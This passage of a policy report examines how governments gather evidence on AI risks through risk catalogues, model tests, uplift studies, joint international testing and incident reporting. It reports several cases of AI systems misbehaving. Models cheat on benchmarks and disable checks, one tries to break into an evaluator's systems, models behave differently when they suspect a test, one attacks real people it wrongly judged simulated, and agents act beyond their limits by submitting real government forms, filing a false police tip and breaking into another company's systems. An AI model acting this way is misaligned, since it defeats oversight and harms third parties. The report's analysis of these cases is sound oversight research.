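| **Finished when** | Participants broadly agree on the priorities | Participants broadly agree on the updated priorities | Each entry has a dated finding or an explained gap |
| **Prevalence** | As something to study through field tests | As a named priority for some harms | As a rate, with its uncertainty |
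| **Exposure** | In part, through usage data and field tests | In part, including people who do not use AI | By group and country |
| **Effect of rules** | Out of scope | Mostly out of scope | Required |

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science on harms such as AI-made child abuse images comparatively mature, and say the main obstacles are standards and adoption. For those harms, the missing evidence is on which rules or incentives would get developers to act, and a technical agenda that excludes policy research is not designed to produce it.

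### Why a catalogue is not enough

The AI Risk Repository, the public risk database mentioned earlier, has a different limitation. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected published classifications of AI risk, extracted every risk they named, and sorted them into 24 categories. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 classifications, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). A later version of the paper reports 1,612 risks from 65 classifications, and by June 2026 Saeri and colleagues were citing 1,725 from 74.

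The number of risks in the database more than doubled because Slattery and colleagues read more documents, and it would have grown even if AI had not changed. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, "without interpretation", so the database includes any risk described in those sources, whether or not anyone has observed it.

The number of entries in a category is a poor guide to its importance. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems, makes up about 1% of the entries, but it tied for the highest average score when Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate severity. The largest category, AI that is not capable or reliable enough for its task, has 9% of the entries and was not among the five rated most severe.

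Some categories are too broad to assess as a single risk. The fraud category, for example, also includes student plagiarism and the creation of humiliating sexual images. These harms have different victims and remedies, and no single likelihood could describe them all.

The repository is good at showing what other lists leave out. Slattery and colleagues found that the average classification mentioned 8 of the 24 categories and that none covered all of them. A government that adopted one unchanged would, on average, miss two-thirds of the categories. The repository is a good way to decide which risks need an entry in the evidence base, but someone still has to fill in the entries.

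The survey by Saeri and colleagues attempts to estimate the likelihood and severity of AI risks. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The researchers stress that these figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The estimates may also be skewed upwards, since experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their colleagues. Most of the panel (79%) came from Europe or North America.

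A regulator can learn even less about countermeasures from the survey. When the experts considered a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their average estimate for catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The drop suggests that the experts think some measures would help, but it doesn't show which ones.

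### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI risks "uneven". They count AI-generated media and cybersecurity among the well-documented risks, but their discussions of evidence gaps show that the evidence is also uneven within each risk, including fraud.

| Risk | Evidence from real use | Evidence from tests and theory | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
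| **Sexual deepfakes** | A ten-country survey, school reports and police cases | Tests of how well people spot fakes | How common abuse is in schools |
| **Fraud** | Documented cases | Tests of how well people spot fakes | Frequency and losses |
| **Manipulation** | Known influence campaigns with little sign of wide sharing | Large experiments on persuasion | Whether the effects hold outside experiments |
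| **Cyberattacks** | Reports of criminals and state-linked groups using AI | Benchmarks and hacking competitions | How much of the rise in attacks AI caused |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Little in public, since much of the data is classified | Knowledge tests and harmless substitute tasks | Whether AI helps someone complete a real weapon |
| **Loss of control** | No case, since systems have lacked the necessary abilities | Laboratory demonstrations and theory | How likely it is |

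The evidence on manipulation includes some of the largest experiments but still has worrying gaps. In one study of nearly 77,000 people, conversations with AI moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, AI changed people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. These experiments may overstate the effect in ordinary life, where people hear competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, but that low share may reflect how hard AI text is to recognise.

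It is hard to establish whether AI has caused an increase in cyberattacks. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. That is strong evidence that attackers use AI, but attacks might also have increased for other reasons, or companies might have become better at noticing them. Evidence on cyberattacks also goes out of date fastest. The International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues had reported that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

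For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly about the first step of the causal chain. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Someone building a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult work by hand, and experts disagree about how much those barriers still protect us. Researchers test harmless substitute tasks because a realistic experiment might break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons, so there will always be some doubt about how far the results apply.

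An evidence base should record why an entry is empty. The fraud entries are empty largely because nobody has collected the data systematically, and a government could fund a survey and have results within a year or two. Part of the entry on biological weapons will stay empty because the decisive experiment is illegal and dangerous. For loss of control, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe risk assessment as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and only the disaster itself would settle how likely it is. Waiting for better data can be sensible for fraud, but for the other two risks the data may not arrive until the harm has occurred.

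## Testing models in ways that countries can compare

Much of the evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A regulator can rely on a test from another country only if the score supports a claim about risk and the testers explain how they got the score.

### From a score to a claim about risk

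Testers get from a model to a claim about risk in four steps. For payment fraud, with invented numbers, the steps might be:

1. **Threat scenario**: a criminal with no technical skills uses an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software tools on its own, to send false invoices to companies.
2. **Task**: testers write 100 requests for such invoices and give the agent simulated email and accounting tools.
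3. **Score**: the agent carries out 60 of the 100 requests.
4. **Inference**: unskilled criminals can now commit a kind of fraud that used to be beyond them.

The score measures how the agent handled 100 simulated requests. Inferring from it that the agent would enable real crimes means assuming that the simulated tools work like real ones, that a criminal would get as much out of the agent as the testers did, and that the same criminal would have failed without it. A claim about money lost would also need evidence on the later steps of the causal chain, from delivery to payment.

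A low score may reflect a refusal or poor instructions rather than a lack of skill, so testers try different prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. They call this capability elicitation. But if they keep adjusting the prompts until the score stops rising, the final score partly reflects how well the prompts fit those questions. To avoid this, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of AI safety institutes, recommends splitting the questions. Testers explore with a handful, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80%, and leave the other 20–30% untouched until the final run.

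### Where the inference breaks

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, may not measure what its name suggests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test that used a "pass rate" to assess how safely AI agents behave. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful request, but on some harmless tasks it also failed if it refused or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that uses tools poorly therefore looks less safe than it is, and a developer could raise its pass rate by making it more skilful but no more cautious.

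Models can also get a good score by cheating. NAAIMES lists cases in which they looked up benchmark answers online or disabled checks that their work was failing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once set up a hacking test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating, but treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

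Even an honest score on a well-made benchmark may be a poor guide to real use. The difference between how a model performs in tests before release and what it does afterwards is called the evaluation gap. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) showed how a small change can create this gap. They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, but their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and dealing with conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

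A regulator who saw only those benchmark scores would have treated the two versions as equally reliable. The researchers used written test prompts, so they showed a gap between two kinds of test but did not measure effects on real users. Even so, a test result applies only to the version of a model that was tested, and a later change of tone can be enough to invalidate it.

The gap may also widen because models recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing test settings from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The finding is from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site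 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it is in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% is not the share of runs with wrong results. In its own audits, Anthropic read the model's internal activity to look for a link between this awareness and behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, its reviewers connected the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Correcting the score would require an estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour and in which direction, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either.

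Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

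Test awareness therefore weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Bad behaviour during a test still shows that the model is capable of it. Testers can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without the cues that give the test away, and then publish the difference. NAAIMES asks testers to report any awareness that a model expresses, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure awareness that a model doesn't express.

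### What uplift studies add

An uplift study directly tests one of the assumptions, that a person would do worse without the AI. Researchers give two groups the same tasks and time. One group may use AI, while the baseline group has only the internet. If the researchers assign people at random, a larger difference in success than chance would explain is probably due to the AI.

Two biology studies from February 2026 reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest of its kind. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an earlier cybersecurity study that Meta ran with its own staff.

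| | Biology on a computer | Biology in a laboratory | Hacking (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 57 novices: 10 without a science or technical background and 47 with one | 153 novices | 62 employees, half of them novices |
| **Tasks** | Eight sets of questions, coding tasks and agent tasks | Hands-on tasks that stand in for a more dangerous procedure | Two hacking challenges of similar difficulty |
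| **Time** | Two months for the written questions, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | June to August 2025 | One session for each challenge |
| **Comparison** | Novices with the internet only | Novices with the internet only | The same people on the earlier challenge, with the internet only |
| **Main result** | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the main sequence with AI and 6.6% without | No significant gain for novices or experts |
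| **95% interval** | 2.63 to 6.87 times | For a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate, around an estimate of 1.4 | Not given here, as the design cannot isolate the AI's effect |

The two biology results are compatible. AI can answer questions, but much laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many biology benchmarks consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language, and a model's high score on them is weak evidence of what a beginner can do in a laboratory with its help.

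The large effect on computer tasks depends heavily on who took part, because only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions. But the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so people more skilled at using the models might have gained more.

The laboratory trial found no significant gain from AI, but it was too small to show that AI doesn't help. Only nine people finished the main sequence, four with AI and five without. Those numbers give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial could have missed an effect that nearly doubled a novice's chance of finishing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as the trial had.

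The trial is evidence against a very large effect, since a study of this size would probably have detected it if AI had enabled a quarter of the novices to finish. More than nine in ten people in each group failed, so the models of mid-2025 did not make the average beginner competent within a few months. But the result does not extend to trained biologists, to people with more time, or to the much stronger models released since. In exploratory analyses, the researchers also found signs that AI made it easier to start tasks and get further through them, but further studies would need to confirm this.

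Meta's study shows why the comparison group matters. Every participant attempted one challenge without AI and then a different one with it. Practice on the first challenge could have improved the second score, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have lowered it. Half the participants should have used AI first. The study also used Llama 3 405B, a model from 2024, so even a perfect design would reveal little about hacking with the models of late 2026.

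Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and developers may have replaced the tested models by the time results come out. Benchmarks are quick enough to run on every new model. Governments could do that and occasionally repeat an uplift study to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do with a model's help.

### What happened when countries tested together

The AI safety institutes formed their international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member.

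The network began with a statement of what a good risk assessment looks like, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The members agreed on six qualities:

- **Actionable**: it can inform measures in proportion to the risk, for example by comparing the risk with a level of tolerance set in advance.
- **Transparent**: the methods and results are open as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
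- **Comprehensive**: it uses several methods and connects them to real harms.
- **Multistakeholder**: it draws on other disciplines and on people whom the system may affect.
- **Iterative**: assessors repeat it as systems change, including after release.
- **Reproducible**: outsiders can repeat it and check the result.

Like the Bletchley signatories, the members wanted to share the science but make their own decisions. Each remained free to adapt assessments to its own law and to weigh risks against benefits in its own way.

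The members then tried testing together, starting with a pilot in November 2024 and then running two exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise on conversation, and Seah and colleagues describe the one on agents. Nine of the ten members took part in both, and the United States is not listed as a participant in either.

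| | Conversation (Vij and colleagues) | Agents (Seah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with the scores anonymised | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| **Languages** | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu |
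| **Tasks** | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
| **Average share of responses that people judged acceptable or safe** | 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other | 46% for one model and 23% for the other |
| **Differences between languages** | All within about 10–15% of English | From 33% to 57% for one model, and from 14% to 35% for the other |
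| **Disagreement between AI graders and people** | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one grader and 23–41% for the other |

The agent exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by UK AISI. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The scores for agents are much lower than those for conversation, but the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success. Seah and colleagues take the drop as a sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but do not treat its size as meaningful. Differences between languages within an exercise are easier to interpret, though several things besides the models could have caused them.

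In both exercises, an AI model graded the responses and then people graded them too. In the conversation exercise, they disagreed most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one user had a lock of another person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The AI grader accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. In the exercise with agents, some AI graders passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while human graders failed it because it had already begun the task.

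The disagreement rates for agents are worse than they look. People passed about 35% of the agents' responses, averaged across both models, so a grader that failed every response without reading it would have disagreed with people about 35% of the time. The AI graders' disagreement rates reached 36% and 41% in their worst languages, where they may have added little or nothing.

A regulator also needs to know whether an AI grader tends to be too lenient or too strict. Suppose people would pass 40% of responses and the grader disagrees with them on 20%. If all its errors are lenient, the measured pass rate will be 60%. If half are lenient and half strict, the rate will be 40%, which is correct even though a fifth of the individual marks are wrong. Seah and colleagues found that the AI graders were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin. An uncorrected comparison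 between Mandarin and another language could therefore show a difference in safety that came entirely from the grading.

A literally translated prompt can fail to test the same thing under another country's laws. Canada's institute translated the prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong, then judged the responses by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything.

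Testing agents made translation harder because the institutes had to translate about 1,000 software tools as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked the person up, the tool could fail, and the agent might get a worse safety score in that language because of the testers' mistake. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that uneven translation made the safety results less reliable.

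In the agent exercise, the AI grader had to identify the type of task before marking the response. France's institute pointed out that the testers already knew the type. It wrote a simpler prompt that skipped this step and added a question about whether the tools had failed, which would help distinguish unsafe behaviour from a malfunction.

South Korea's institute varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each step. It found no significant difference in how the agent behaved. Model size made more difference, with larger models generally passing more often. This was only one exercise, so temperature may still matter in other tests, but the results suggest that some apparent obstacles to comparing tests may be small.

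Some of the smaller gaps between languages may be due to chance. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once for the main results. In the conversation exercise, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so subjectivity among the human graders does not seem to have been the main cause.

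Both exercises mostly tested whether countries could agree on how to mark outputs produced in one place. This is useful, but they did little to test whether separate laboratories could run a test from scratch and get the same result, which is harder. Singapore's institute ran nearly all the conversation and fraud tests on its own platform and sent the outputs to the others for marking. Japan and Australia each repeated the conversation exercise in one language, and France and South Korea ran variations on the agent exercise.

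This division of work also affects who can verify the findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the conversation exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili responses, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that it had direct access to either model. It did somewhat more in the agent exercise, writing ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Even so, a government that can only mark another country's outputs has to trust that country on every earlier step.

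### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

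The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name and shifted its stated purpose from assessing risks towards improving measurement. Its 2026 guide describes building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI. This is a more modest aim than the "shared scientific basis for risk assessments" it promised in 2024, but it may be easier to sustain, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a test should have a large enough sample. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), promised to keep advocating in the network for US interests as well as for rigorous measurement.

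The network's members completed the guide, their first statement of best practice, in July 2026. It builds on draft American guidance and covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model scores the answers. Its most useful advice for comparing results between countries is to separate how testers obtain responses from how they score them. Scoring should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. If the aim is to see how models respond to the same prompt, testers should hold the prompt and settings constant.

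The guide doesn't cover uplift studies or tests of agents, safeguards, or how models tend to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so the members have agreed on how to produce a score but not on what a regulator may conclude from it. They plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes have published advice on some of the gaps. France's institute recommends that testers with little money or time start by asking whose decision the test will inform and which result would change it. Singapore's explains how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone.

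### What a test report must state

A regulator abroad has usually seen neither the test nor the model's raw outputs, so it needs answers to ten questions to decide whether to rely on the result. NAAIMES already asks testers to record many of these answers, and the joint exercises show what can go wrong without them.

| Question | What the testers should state | What may go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
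| **Why did they test?** | The threat scenario, the ability in question and the decision the result should inform | Readers apply the score to a different risk |
| **What did they test?** | The exact model version, the date, the company serving it, and whether safeguards were on | The public uses a version that behaves differently |
| **What were the tasks?** | How many there were, where they came from, who translated them, and for which country's law and culture | A prompt tests for a crime that is legal locally |
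| **How hard did they try?** | The prompts, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, with the settings they rejected | A weak test passes for a weak model |
| **What counted as success?** | The full scoring rule, with refusals, harmful acts and technical failures counted separately | An incompetent agent looks dangerous, or a dangerous one looks safe |
| **Who marked the answers?** | How often AI and human graders disagreed in each language, and in which direction | A lenient grader makes one language look safer |
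| **How certain is the score?** | The number of runs and an interval around the result | Readers treat noise as a difference between countries |
| **Compared with what?** | The score of people without AI, and of earlier models | Nobody can tell how much risk the model adds |
| **Did the model cheat or notice the test?** | The cases found, how the testers searched, and any measured effect on the score | A reassuring result reflects good behaviour under observation |
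| **What follows?** | The claim the testers think the score supports, the assumptions behind it, and what would overturn it | The regulator has to guess, or relies on a headline |

How closely two tests must match before their scores can be compared depends on what the scores are for. If a law imposes a duty on companies whose models score above a threshold, a few points can decide whether a company has to comply, so the settings and grading have to match closely. A regulator who only wants to know whether models are getting better at hacking can accept looser matching if each tester keeps its method constant. For harms that have not happened yet, a score is only one input to a risk assessment, and experts still have to estimate what it implies.

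Testers can't publish everything on the list. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous material such as test questions on weapons and hacking, and details of how testers got round a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also make them less useful, because developers may end up training models on them. Testers could instead share the full material confidentially with a second institute, which would rerun a sample of the tasks and publish only whether it got the same result. The second institute would need direct access to the same version of the model, which only the developer can grant if the model is closed.

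## Gathering evidence from systems in use

Tests show how a model handles chosen tasks, but not how often people bring a problem to it in ordinary life, who those people are, or what happens to them afterwards. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. This figure depends on who uses the system, so a benchmark could not have produced it.

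Real use also creates situations that testers didn't plan for. In 2026 Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them. Anthropic was still testing the model, so a regulator who collects evidence only on released products would have missed the episode.

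### Four channels and their biases

Evidence from use reaches governments in four main ways.

| | Mandatory incident reports | Public incident databases | Developers' usage and misuse reports | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | The developer | Volunteers, or software that reads the news | The developer | Researchers |
| **Trigger** | An event that fits a legal definition | A published story | The developer's own decision | An agreement with the developer, or a researcher's own test of a public model |
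| **Deadline** | Days or weeks, usually from discovery | None | None | None, unless the agreement sets one |
| **Who sees it** | A regulator, with summaries for the public at most | Everyone | Everyone | The researchers, and the public if the developer agrees |
| **Bias** | Misses what the developer fails to notice and what the definition leaves out | Favours dramatic events and famous companies | Favours misuse that the developer caught | Favours cooperative developers and the questions they accept |

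The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an incident monitor that draws on news articles and uses AI to write the summaries. It has at least two entries for a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and, from nine days later, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026). A count of entries would therefore include that incident more than once, and it would miss a fraud that no journalist covered.

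Developers' own reports can draw on far more data than newspapers can, but they are harder to check. OpenAI could search an enormous number of conversations for signs of suicidal planning, but it decided what counted as a sign, and outsiders can't repeat the search. Developers' reports on criminals whose accounts they have closed also leave out the criminals they failed to detect.

### What the reporting rules require

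Mandatory reports should be the least selective source of evidence, since a company can't simply choose not to report. How much evidence they provide depends on the wording of each rule.

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, as passed in 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with or theft of a model; harm on a catastrophic scale; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
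| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| **EU AI Act**, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
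| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems, once those duties apply | The provider of the system | The same | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority of the country where it happened |
| **OECD common reporting framework** (2025) | Anyone who chooses to | An event that caused harm or plausibly could | None | Whoever runs a database that uses the form |

The deadlines look very different, but they start only when the developer learns of the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a crime to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, who complained of a delay of about two months. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the time between detection and notification by a few days, but not the weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Hoefer therefore treats the timing of the event,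 its detection and its notification separately. A regulator that collected all three dates could compare how long developers take to notice their own incidents, which may be more useful than knowing who files fastest.

The choice of trigger can matter even more than the deadline. SB 53 did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's triggers require deaths, injuries or damage on a very large scale, and the break-in caused none of these. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

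In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving go in a different category, which helps investigators distinguish problems with the model from problems with its users.

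The agencies also asked for reports of near-misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have become incidents. Serious accidents are rare, so regulators learn slowly if they wait for them. Near-misses are more common and can show which safeguard keeps failing. The agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the AI agents did and look for root causes, but developers don't have to comply. In September 2026 the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

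Governments can set different rules for which events must be reported and still pool what they learn, as long as everyone records the same facts. The OECD framework provides a common form for this, with 29 fields, seven of them essential. However, the form can't recover events that went unrecorded because no law required a record.

### Why a count is not a rate

Even complete records of incidents, such as a national register of cases in which AI agents exceed their limits, would not show a regulator whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

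| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported incidents** | 50 | 100 | Doubled |
| **Tasks that agents carried out** | 10 million | 40 million | Quadrupled |
| **Reported incidents per million tasks** | 5 | 2.5 | Halved |
| **Share of incidents that developers report** | 25% | 10% | Fell by more than half |
| **Actual incidents per million tasks** | 20 | 25 | Rose by a quarter |

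If agents went wrong slightly more often and developers reported a much smaller share of the cases, a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had doubled, and the industry could truthfully reply that the reported rate had halved. Both would have missed the two underlying changes.

To work out the last row, the regulator needs two numbers that the register doesn't contain. The first is a measure of use, such as tasks, conversations or hours of running time. The choice of measure affects the result, because an agent that works alone for ten hours has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a single question. The second is the share of incidents that get reported. An auditor could estimate it by looking for incidents in a random sample of logs and counting how many of those incidents appear in the register. Comparisons between countries also need to account for this share, because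 a country whose developers report incidents more honestly can otherwise seem to have more dangerous AI.

The American and EU incident-reporting duties require facts about the event but not figures on how much the system is used. Developers have those figures and the logs, so they could calculate an incident rate, but outsiders usually can't.

### What developers know and others don't

The gap is widest for models that nobody outside the company can use. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably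 responsible for most of the acceleration.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could have reached a calmer conclusion, that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The results from unreleased models rule that out. According to Mowshowitz, METR put the rate of progress at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

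METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusion but little of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

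Those terms are better than no disclosure, but they don't let anyone check the result. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about parts of it. Another team might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5 from the same data. A government that relies on the assessment has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

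Outside reviewers can still alert the public to open questions it would not otherwise have known about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

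The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a different review in October but redacted nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report. The later team had to leave out far more because it saw far more. A developer could avoid redactions by showing evaluators nothing sensitive.

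### Reasons for secrecy, and ways round it

Firms have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as facts about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Users' conversations are private. Candid incident reports also carry legal risk, which leads lawyers to discourage firms from writing down dangers.

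The worry that publishing evidence would accelerate competitors is harder to judge. If fast progress is dangerous, then publishing methods that speed it up is dangerous too. But a company would also want to keep those methods secret for profit, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The worry is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence than against publishing it.

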